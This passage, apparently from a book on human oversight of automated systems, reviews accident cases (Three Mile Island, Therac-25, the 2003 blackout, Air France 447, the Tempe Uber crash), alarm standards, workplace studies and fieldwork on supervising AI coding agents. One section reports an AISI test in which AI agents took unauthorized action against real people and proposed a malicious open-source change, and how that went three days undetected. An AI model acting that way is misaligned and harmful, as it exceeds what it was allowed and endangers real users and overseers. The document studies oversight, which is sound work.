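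An aircraft in flight has no such state. It has to keep moving to stay up, and over an ocean it may be hours from a runway. The nearest equivalent is a system in some small aircraft that can fly to an airport and land after a passenger presses a button, but this takes many minutes and depends on working sensors. If the airspeed readings are false, neither the autopilot nor the crew has reliable airspeed information. The pilots then have to set the aircraft's pitch and engine power to values known to be safe and hold them while they work out which instruments to trust.

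## Accident investigations: what happened when the operator was needed

Casner's pilots followed false speed readings in a simulator, where nobody could get hurt. Accident investigators study people who were doing their ordinary jobs, often with equipment they had used for months or years. They can also trace a failure to a manager's decision or an unanswered memo, which researchers cannot do in a laboratory experiment. But investigators study one event at a time and have no comparison group. Five of the six cases below ended in an accident, and in the sixth, people stopped the harm.

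### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, equipment failures at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania raised the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a control room light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, though it seemed to show that the valve had closed.

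Emergency pumps started automatically. They would have prevented damage to the reactor core, even with the valve open, if the operators had left them alone. But the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because the water level was high in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure. Their training had conditioned them not to let this tank fill up.

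In this kind of leak, a high water level in the pressurizer is misleading. As the pressure falls, water elsewhere in the system starts to boil, and the steam pushes water into the pressurizer even though the system as a whole is losing it. No instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam, though someone could have worked it out from the pressure and temperature displayed in the control room. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and inspections years later showed that about half of it had melted.

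The operators had more than two hours in which they could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve in the same pipe. But they did not correctly understand the plant's condition, and the emergency procedure for a stuck valve did not make clear that coolant would keep escaping until they closed the second one.

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and the operators closed a second valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned in a memo that the same mistake could have very serious results under other conditions, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company had sent no new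 instructions by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, 13 months after the memo.

Other investigators had concluded that the fundamental cause was "operator error". The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it thought that "operator error" did not explain why they turned it down, and pointed to their training, the confusing procedures, the control room and the unheeded warning. Given these deficiencies, the commissioners were convinced such an accident was "eventually inevitable". They recommended better training, and instruments that show the actual position of valves.

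### Alarm floods

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell far behind and then jammed. Engineers use the term "alarm flood" for alarms that arrive faster than an operator can deal with them.

Alarm floods happen because designers usually choose alarms one at a time. Alarms for low pressure, high temperature and a stopped pump are each sensible, but a single failure can set off all of them at once. If 100 alarms arrive in five minutes, the operator has an average of three seconds for each, including those that only signal a consequence of a problem another alarm has already signalled.

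Too many alarms are also a problem during normal operation, because an operator who is used to seeing dozens of them lit can easily overlook a new one. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room.

Process industries now have standards for alarm systems. In 1994, two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. Five years later, a British association of equipment users published a guide, EEMUA 191. An American standard (ISA-18.2) and an international one (IEC 62682) followed, with similar targets.

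| Measure, for each operator | Typical target |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal running | About one alarm every 10 minutes, and no more than two |
| Time spent in a flood, meaning more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes | Less than 1 percent, or about 14 minutes a day |
| Mix of priorities | About 80 percent low, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high |

The standards also state that an alarm should exist only if the operator must respond to it and has time to do so. Engineers review each alarm and record its likely cause, the right response and what happens if nobody responds. They remove alarms that need no response, and can program the system to suppress those that merely follow from a known event, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump the operator has just switched off.

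A plant needs to meet the flood target as well as the average target. An average of one alarm every 10 minutes is 144 a day, so a plant with 100 alarms in five minutes and none for the rest of the day would be well within the average target.

There is little evidence that these targets prevent accidents. The targets come mainly from surveys of plants and engineers' judgment of what an operator can handle. A company that adopts them often changes its displays and training at the same time, so a drop in incidents would not show which change had helped. Managers can also meet a target by deleting an alarm that somebody needed. Still, nobody can think about a new alarm every three seconds, and removing alarms that need no response makes the remaining ones more worth checking, just as a lower false alarm rate does.

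### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated tumors with radiation. Eleven were in use in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) pieced together what happened from lawsuits and government records.

The operator worked at a screen outside the shielded treatment room. When the machine detected a problem classed as minor, it paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P" for "proceed". The operator could do this five times before having to fully reset the machine. Some error messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 malfunctions on some days. Most had nothing to do with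 patient safety. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to them, and that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, corrected the entry and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". According to the screen, it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested, so she pressed P to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up from the table when the machine fired again. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Simulations done after the accident indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second,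 compared with about 200 rads in a typical treatment.

Three weeks after this accident, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. She remembered exactly what she had done, and she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, repeated the steps until they could reproduce the fault. It depended on how fast she corrected the entry, because the machine took about 8 seconds to set its magnets and could miss a change made during that time. She had become quick through practice, which made the fault more likely.

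Nobody could have interrupted a dose that took less than a second. The operator's only decision came afterward, when the screen wrongly showed that the patient had received almost nothing. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had more than nine months to act between the first overdose and the first one in Tyler. In July 1985, an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, pressed P repeatedly while the screen showed "no dose", and an AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL investigated this accident, yet in February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that its machine could not have caused a patient's burns and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

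After the Hamilton accident, the Canadian regulator asked AECL to stop operators from resuming treatment with a single key after a dose-rate fault. AECL only reduced the number of retries from five to three. The regulator's change might have spared the Tyler patient the second burst, but not the first. The remedy AECL announced in February 1987 went further. Leveson and Turner report that it included a circuit, separate from the software, that would shut off the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength. Bainbridge had recommended this kind of automatic protection for any failure that does harm within seconds.

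An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software fault. It also had independent protective circuits, so when students at the University of Chicago made unusual corrections at the keyboard, the machine blew fuses and nobody was hurt.

### The 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The trouble began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the transmission lines around Cleveland and Akron. Shortly after 14:14, the software that produced alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements, and the operators could still have looked them up. But they did not know they needed to, because the system was not set up to alert them when the alarm software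 failed.

From 15:05 to 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. None was carrying more than its emergency limit. Each shutdown shifted more power onto the remaining lines. The operators' screens showed no alarms for the shutdowns or the added load.

The FirstEnergy operators did get warnings by telephone. At 14:32, a neighboring utility called about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. A nuclear plant and the regional grid coordinators also called about possible problems. The operators trusted the lack of alarms on their own system over what other people told them, which is the omission form of automation bias. They also rarely passed the warnings on to one another. One of them worked across the hall, and each kept a separate handwritten log.

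Two servers failed and automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that every program was running. The alarm program was among them, but it was still frozen. The staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming through, and first heard about the alarm problem from an operator at 15:42.

Another major line shut down at 16:05:57, and after that nobody could stop the blackout from spreading. The operators had an hour from the loss of the first line, but only 24 minutes from the time they understood that their alarms had failed. The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line shut down could have averted the wider blackout. That is about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost. The operators had the authority to do this, but they had never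 practiced for an emergency on a simulator, and FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting demand. The decision would also have been hard to make, because if cutting power to part of Cleveland had prevented the blackout, many people would have seen only the outage that the operators caused.

The North American Electric Reliability Council's report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) partly blames the operators for not noticing that no new alarm had appeared in more than 90 minutes. This seems harsh, because people are bad at noticing that something has failed to happen, as Skitka's participants were. A computer can easily detect this, for example by sending a test alarm every minute and alerting someone if it does not arrive.

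The Task Force's first demand was to make the grid's reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties for breaking them. It also called for better training and certification of operators, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004).

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The flight control system, which the Flight Safety Foundation described as "reacting as designed", rejected the data, switched off the autopilot and the automatic throttle, and went into a mode with fewer protections against dangerous maneuvers.

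The copilots knew that they were now flying the aircraft, but they had to work out why and follow the procedure for unreliable speed readings. The French accident investigators' *Final Report* (BEA, 2012) found that the crew never connected the lost readings with this procedure. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

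According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, before the captain returned. The descent from cruising flight to the sea took about four and a half minutes, and nobody survived.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew did not act on it. Its later behavior may have confused them further. When the measured speed fell very low, the system treated the readings as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could raise the measured speed and set the warning off again, so a pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

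Neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings. Nearly all the pilots in Casner's later experiment were also misled by false speed readings, which suggests that the two copilots were not unusually poor pilots. The authorities already knew that these probes could ice up but had not required airlines to replace them.

The BEA made 25 recommendations, including better cockpit design and better training for pilots, instructors and inspectors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*. It also asked for a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds.

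### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at 45 miles per hour along a road in Tempe, Arizona, with one person behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It never predicted her path correctly and did not slow the car for her.

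The software recognized that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it could no longer avoid the crash within the braking limits that Uber had set, and Uber's design did not allow emergency braking just to make a crash less severe, relying on the operator to do that. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about five seconds when she looked up, about a second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour, and the pedestrian died.

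How much time the operator had depended on whether she was already watching the road. An operator who waited for the car to reach its limits would have had 1.2 seconds, less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found. Someone watching the road could have acted earlier. The car covered more than 100 meters in 5.6 seconds, and a driver who took 2.72 seconds to brake and then braked hard would have stopped in about 84 meters. This assumes that a person could have seen the pedestrian as early as the sensors did, which is uncertain at night, but the NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

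The Volvo that Uber modified came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's system turned both off during tests. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 runs, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. Cameras filmed the remaining one, but the company rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Arizona later prosecuted her. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

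After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention as they drove, and made Volvo's safety systems, including automatic braking, available during tests. The automatic braking is probably the most dependable of these changes. Judging by Skitka's two-person crews, two operators may not notice more hazards than one, though a colleague in the next seat would discourage an operator from watching television. The NTSB also recommended that companies submit safety assessments to federal regulators before testing, and that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test and include a plan for managing inattentive operators.

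### A harmful change that people stopped

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It gave them access to the open internet and had some of their safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve.

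The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused the change. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had warned the maintainer that it was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). During the discussion that followed, Demir began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used an AI model to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

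The arrangement helped them because a proposed change does nothing until the maintainer accepts it. They had no deadline and could have left the change alone if they had remained unsure. Demir could also test the code himself instead of relying on anyone's description of it, whereas the operator in Tyler had only the machine's incorrect dose reading to go on.

The maintainer also took an outsider's warning seriously, whereas in several of the accidents those in charge discounted useful information from people outside the control room. When the first patient injured by the Therac-25 told the technician, "You burned me", the technician replied that this was impossible. FirstEnergy's operators dismissed a caller's correct report that a line had disconnected.

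AISI's own oversight worked less well. Its staff discovered the unauthorized activity on July 28, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened the controls on internet access and added monitoring that works while a test is running (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

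### What failed in each case

| Case | Signal | Time budget | Skill | Authority | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Failed: light showed the command, not the valve | Enough: over 2 hours | Failed: little training for serious accidents | Enough | Failed: a warning went unheeded |
| Therac-25 | Failed: screen showed almost no dose | Failed: under 1 second | Enough | Enough | Failed: maker denied that overdoses were possible |
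| 2003 blackout | Failed: alarms stopped silently | Enough: 1 hour from the first line loss | Failed: no emergency practice | Enough, but unused | Failed: computer staff and operators did not compare notes |
| Air France 447 | Failed: false speed readings | Failed: under 1 minute | Failed: no practice in hand flying at high altitude | Enough | Failed: known probe fault remained |
| Tempe | Failed: no useful warning, though the road was in view | Enough only for someone already watching | Enough | Enough | Failed: weak supervision |
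| Open-source project | Worked: anyone could test the code | Enough: no deadline | Enough | Enough | Mixed: AISI noticed after three days |

This classification simplifies the cases and has no column for attention, which failed in Tempe. Still, the operators in all five accidents had the authority to intervene. The Therac-25 operator could have declined to press P, and FirstEnergy's operators could have cut demand. A rule that lets a person stop a machine would have changed little, because the operators did not know they needed to intervene or found out too late.

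More time would not always have helped operators. The crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours and misunderstood the plant for most of that time. A correct indication of the valve's position would probably have helped them more than another hour.

### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators know the outcome of the accident they are studying. Knowing that the valve at Three Mile Island was open, they can pick out the few readings that pointed to it from among more than 100 alarms. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who have learned the outcome of an event rate it as more likely than people who haven't, even when asked to ignore what they know. The same bias can make an operator's mistake look more obvious than it was. FirstEnergy's operators ignored several telephone calls that turned out to matter. To judge how unreasonable that was, we would need to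 know how many similar calls they received on days when nothing was wrong.

Investigators also have to decide which cause to put first. The operator in Tempe and the crew at Three Mile Island both failed to take an action that would probably have prevented the harm, and both worked for organizations that had prepared them badly. The NTSB put the operator first and the company second, while the President's Commission refused to call operator error the fundamental cause. Part of the difference is that the operator in Tempe was watching television, while the crew at Three Mile Island was trying to understand the plant. The rest depends on the investigators' purpose, since those who want to prevent the next accident will look for causes that a company or a regulator can change. This may also be why investigators found organizational failures in every accident in the table, since people who look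 for weaknesses in a large organization will nearly always find some.

The most serious limitation is that successful interventions rarely produce a report. Suppose two groups of plants each have 1,000 dangerous faults, and operators catch 990 in the first group and 900 in the second. The first group will have 10 accidents and the second 100, and in every one investigators will find that the operators failed to catch the fault. Investigators cannot tell from the reports that one group caught 99 percent of its faults and the other 90 percent, because nobody recorded how many faults there were. For the same reason, readers cannot tell from these five accidents and the open-source case whether human oversight usually fails or usually works.

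Even known problems often go unreported. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the Food and Drug Administration learned of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals. The blown fuses on the Therac-20 seemed only a nuisance until a physicist connected them with the deaths in Texas. Aviation has had a confidential system for reporting near misses since the 1970s, but reporting is voluntary, so the system cannot show how often near misses happen.

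Nobody counts the times an operator noticed something odd, made a small correction and went on with the shift. The refusal of the harmful code in July 2026 is on record because the agent belonged to a public institute, which traced what the agent had done and published the result. Open-source maintainers reject bad code all the time, and hardly anyone writes a report about it.

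## Observation of people at work in mills, control rooms and laboratories

Small corrections that operators make without any accident report following usually happen in front of colleagues, so a researcher in the room can write them down. Since the 1960s, social scientists and engineers have watched operators on ordinary shifts, recorded their conversations and asked them what they were doing and why.

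### From the pulp to the screen

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, spent about five years studying workplaces that had recently switched to computers. They included three paper mills, a bank and an insurance company, according to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of her 1988 book.

Before the pulp mills installed computer controls, operators judged the pulp by touching and smelling it. Afterward, they had to infer its condition from figures on a screen. One person Zuboff interviewed compared the change to driving "with your lights out and someone else pushing the accelerator". The work was cleaner and safer, but some operators now depended on a machine they did not trust. Others trusted it so completely that they could not recognize a problem on the mill floor unless it also showed on their screens.

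Zuboff called the older skill "action-centered" and the newer one "intellective", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the Age of the Smart Machine by Shoshana Zuboff*. An operator who smells burning insulation in the boiler room knows at once that something is wrong, while one who sees on a screen that fuel use has risen but steam output has not must work out why. Bainbridge had warned that skills fade without practice. The mill operators had a more immediate problem, because even those who could still judge pulp by its smell could not do so from a control room.

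Office workers had similar trouble. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) reports that people find it hard to challenge a figure when they don't know how the computer produced it and have no experience of their own to compare it with. Some made their own checks. Staff at a bank branch kept filling in paper tickets for each transaction after a new system made them unnecessary. "How else can we be sure the system is correct?" their manager asked. A data analyst at another office recalculated most of her figures by hand, so her reports took almost twice as long.

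Managers often dismissed such habits as resistance to change. But the tickets were an independent record, and a bank that got rid of them would need another way to find errors. Managers could also draw the wrong conclusions from a screen. Bill collectors at a chain of stores could not keep up with the accounts their computer sent them, so they entered work they had not done. Their managers saw high productivity and could tell that something was wrong only from the monthly revenue.

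### Who may see the figures

A computer that runs a process also records what the process is doing. Zuboff coined the word "informate" for this second effect. Zuboff (1996), *The Emperor's New Information Economy*, argued that informating threatened managers, whose authority had rested on their command of information. An operator who can see the same figures as the manager can ask the reason for an order. At one mill, workers could at first see the same costs and prices as management, and used them to make profitable changes to the process.

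Most managers restricted workers' access to information but welcomed using computers to watch them, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine*, a close rereading of Zuboff's book, describes the result as a vicious circle. Managers limit what workers may decide, and workers withdraw because they feel they have no say, which gives managers a reason to limit them further. Operators may still be held responsible for a process without being allowed to see the information they need to judge it.

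Zuboff thought competition would eventually force companies to share information more widely. In 1996, she predicted that the managerial hierarchy as people knew it would be gone in about 25 years. It still exists, so access to information does not seem to spread just because the technology allows it.

### Redesigning jobs at Hunsfos

A Norwegian paper mill had already tried giving operators more information and more responsibility together. From 1964 to 1967, researchers worked with the staff of the Hunsfos mill, near Kristiansand, to redesign the jobs in its chemical pulp department. Norway's employers' federation and trade unions jointly sponsored the project. The project's supervisor reported the results in *Socio-technical approach to problems of process control* (Engelstad, 1969).

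The department boiled wood chips in acid, screened out knots and dirt, and bleached some of the pulp. Boiling and bleaching both remove lignin, the substance that holds wood fibers together, so a boilerman who removes less lignin leaves the bleacher more to remove. Each batch took 16 hours from filling the boiler to emptying it, so work on it continued across shifts.

The researchers interviewed employees at every level, studied old production records and charted how a variation in the material at one stage affected later stages. They used the chart to find out who could notice each variation and who could correct it, and these were often different people. About an hour after screening of a batch began, laboratory workers prepared test sheets that showed how clean the pulp was. They sent the sheets to the foreman, who was often away from his office, instead of to the operator, who could have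 adjusted the screens while the batch was still running.

Operators also had little reason to share what they knew. One boilerman had long known that one of the four boilers was especially good for a certain kind of wood, and had kept this to himself. The foremen, who had been among the best operators, spent much of their time doing odd jobs that the operators considered outside their own duties. This kept production going but gave the operators fewer chances to learn.

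| Before | What the mill changed |
|---|---|
| Each operator learned one job | Operators trained for as many of the department's jobs as possible |
| Repairmen came from elsewhere | The group got a repairman for small breakdowns |
| Test results went to the foreman and other departments | An information center on the shop floor displayed measurements |
| Some work areas had no telephone | Each section got one |
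| A bonus rewarded the number of batches | A small additional group bonus rewarded four measures of pulp quality |

Each shift also elected a representative. The quality bonus began in January 1966, and the researchers used it as their main measure of performance. With the average weekly bonus for the first six months set at 100, the average was 145 in the next six months and 124 in both halves of 1967. Operators' contacts with one another rose from 26 to 44 per shift, while their contacts with laboratory technicians stayed at about 38. At meetings in March and August 1966, operators suggested 53 improvements. The company's suggestion scheme had previously drawn about one suggestion a year from the department.

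The most convincing evidence of cooperation is a change in how the operators treated fir pulp, the department's main product. The boilermen went from cooking it more than the standard required to cooking it less, and the bleachers went from bleaching it too little to bleaching it more. Engelstad concluded that the men had stopped trying to get the best result from their own step and had begun to consider the department as a whole.

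Better timber may explain part of the rise in the bonus figures from 100 to 145, since the timber was unusually variable early in 1966 and returned to normal before the summer. The contact counts came from interviews, and people who had just been encouraged to talk to one another may have remembered doing so more often. The experiment also had no comparison department.

When Engelstad presented the work, an audience member asked how he had avoided the Hawthorne effect, an improvement caused by the special attention people receive during a study. He replied that he had not tried to, because he wanted to make the workers' greater interest permanent. The interest did not fully last. In 1967, management turned to market problems and a reconstruction program, the bonus fell from its peak, and some operators said they were disappointed.

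The group also kept running the process to meet its old goal after managers became more concerned about the cost of materials in the summer of 1966. According to Engelstad, this was because nobody had turned the new goal into figures the men could use. Giving operators more freedom to run a process therefore makes it more important to tell them what the company wants from it.

### Following a colleague's work

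At Hunsfos, the researchers tried to make people communicate more. Heath and Luff (1991), in *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, studied the control room for the Bakerloo Line of the London Underground, where staff already communicated constantly, though often without speaking to one another. They observed the staff at work, interviewed them, and made audio and video recordings. A controller kept the trains running as close to the timetable as possible, and an information assistant at the same desk kept passengers informed.

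AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of the study, describes how controllers and their assistants kept track of each other. Each listened to the other's telephone calls while continuing with their own work. An assistant who heard the controller tell a driver to wait could announce the delay without being asked. Controllers muttered the numbers as they worked out changes to the timetable, so the assistant could follow.

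They corrected each other just as indirectly. Once, the controller was on the telephone and had not reacted to a crisis on the train line. The assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the display of train positions and a video monitor, trying to draw the controller's attention to the crisis. Saying outright that the controller had missed something might have seemed like interfering in someone else's job.

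The glance worked as a signal because both people could see the same displays and knew what had already gone wrong that day. Heath and Luff therefore warned against giving each person a separate screen, since a colleague cannot tell what someone is worried about by watching them look at a private monitor. They preferred an electronic timetable that staff could mark with a pen, like the paper one, and that would immediately show everyone the change. FirstEnergy's operators kept separate handwritten logs before the 2003 blackout and had no shared record of this kind.

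The controller and the assistant did different jobs, unlike the paired checkers in the experiments on social loafing. Each paid attention to the other because they needed the information for their own work, and noticed mistakes along the way. This may be a better way to catch mistakes than appointing a second checker, but Heath and Luff did not count how many the staff caught or missed.

This arrangement is also easy to lose. When a programmer supervises an AI agent through a private window, perhaps at home, colleagues cannot overhear the work. If the agent goes wrong, they will find out only if the programmer notices and tells them.

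### Making a noisy plant easier to watch

*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* (2000), by Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns, reports that the hard part for nuclear operators is picking out and pursuing the signs that matter when a great deal else is changing, rather than spotting a faint sign of trouble against a quiet background. For example, an alarm may be lit only because a technician is testing a pump. Mackworth's volunteers, who watched a blank dial for a rare jump, had nearly the opposite difficulty.

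The operators dealt with this by changing what the control room showed them. They made important information stand out, reduced meaningless changes, created new signals, and used the equipment to keep reminders. The boiler operator could do the same by silencing the alarms on a boiler out for repair and putting a note beside the gauge of a pump that has been running warm. If a tank needs refilling in about three hours, the operator could set a temporary alarm at the refill level instead of checking the tank every ten minutes.

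Monitoring of this kind is active work, so Mackworth's half-hour limit may apply less to these operators than to someone staring at a dial. They use what they know about the plant to decide what to look for next, and arrange the displays to help them find it. A laboratory experiment with a fixed display prevents them from doing this, and may make skilled operators look worse than they are.

These findings came mainly from two older control rooms (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001, *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain*). *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports that the researchers then watched 11 operators for about 88 hours at a plant with more automation and more computer displays. These operators also organized their work to keep it manageable, but they had to know more about the interface itself to use the computer displays. An operator can look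 across the room to read a gauge on a wall, but may have to know which page contains a reading on a computer.

An operator may silence an alarm for a good reason and forget to turn it back on. After an accident, an adjustment that made an ordinary shift manageable could look like negligence. Designers could reduce the danger by building temporary alarms into the system and showing each change to the next shift. Banning these adjustments would leave operators with the noise that led them to adjust the alarms.

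### Overseeing AI agents in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) applied this kind of fieldwork to AI agents. They observed a computational biology team that tests whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. The published field notes date from October to December 2025. Passi and Singh divide oversight work into three practices by when it happens.

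| Practice | When | What the person does | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Before the agent starts | Limits its access and spending, revises its plan, explains the task | Too little guidance leaves the agent to guess, and too much defeats the purpose of delegating |
| Real-time monitoring | While it works | Follows its actions, approves intermediate results, stops it if necessary | The agent may act faster than a person can understand what it is doing |
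| Post-hoc auditing | After it finishes | Reconstructs what it did, corrects mistakes, runs it again | The records are long and scattered |

In one test that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents had to find which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour just to read them.

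Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight also depends on four conditions:

- **Knowledge.** The person understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation.** They can see and interpret its intermediate steps as well as its answer.
- **Control.** They can restrict its tools and data, and forbid certain actions.
- **Timely intervention.** They can pause, redirect or undo its work before errors build up.

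Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. The major accidents showed that the authority to intervene is not enough. In the systems Passi and Singh examined, builders concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because it is easier to add a confirmation prompt than to give a usable account of what the agent has done.

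### A correct answer from the wrong method

In one of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies near a small light to compare how fast the flies moved when the light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly, then average those averages across the group. It produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted range, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded.

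When they reviewed how it had reached the result, they found that it had used one fly's data to represent all the flies. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. Ryo (a pseudonym), the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Someone who checks only that an answer is right can approve a method that fails on the next case. Suppose five flies move at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 millimeters per second. Their average speed is 5, and an agent that used only the third fly would also report 5. If the third fly in the next video moves at 9 and the other speeds stay the same, the average is 5.8, but the agent will report 9.

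Ryo also had a quick way to check an agent's work on another task, identifying when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines did not alternate, the analysis had gone wrong somewhere. Ryo did not need to repeat the agent's calculation to see that its result could not describe a walking fly. Bainbridge thought people could still make this kind of judgment.

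But some errors don't show in the plot. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The lines in the plot would still alternate and look reasonable.

Passi and Singh present the leg plot as an example of real-time monitoring. But the team ran its agents and examined the results and records afterward, without watching continuously, so the plot is better evidence of what a person should look at than of whether anyone can look in time. The team also had the time and expertise to look for mistakes, because its job was to evaluate agents. A scientist using an agent to finish a paper might have accepted the fly result.

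The team also had to decide how much help to give an agent before it started. A short prompt gave it the data and the goal, while a long one added intermediate steps and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task and make the agent appear more capable than it was. "What would we call cheating?" she asked at a meeting. In one small test, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run.

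In a laboratory experiment on oversight, the researchers decide what counts as an error before the participants arrive. Rachel's team had to settle this by arguing before it could judge whether an agent had succeeded.

### Who may question whom

Rejecting a machine's answer at work may mean contradicting a manager, a colleague or the people who designed the system, whereas a participant in an experiment can usually reject it without offending anyone. Zuboff asked in 1981 whether power would pass to those who understood the computer, since everyone else would find its results hard to dispute.

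Once operators at Hunsfos had the measurements and could do one another's jobs, foremen had less to do. In 1968, the mill began an experiment with a team of operators running two paper machines without shift foremen. Nine months later, according to Engelstad, productivity was developing very satisfactorily. He thought foremen might keep a useful role if they were trained to plan and to deal with other departments, but that otherwise it might be better to phase them out.

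Ryo could reject a correct number because his laboratory had an accepted way to analyze groups of flies and the agent had no standing in the team. An employee whose manager chose the agent and wants the result that afternoon is in a weaker position. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations decide in advance who can stop an agent, cancel its access, demand that it repeat the work, or contest a result before anyone relies on it. Organizations can easily grant these powers formally, but people may still hesitate to use them, just as the assistant on the Bakerloo Line could have spoken up but tried a glance first.

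### What an observer cannot count

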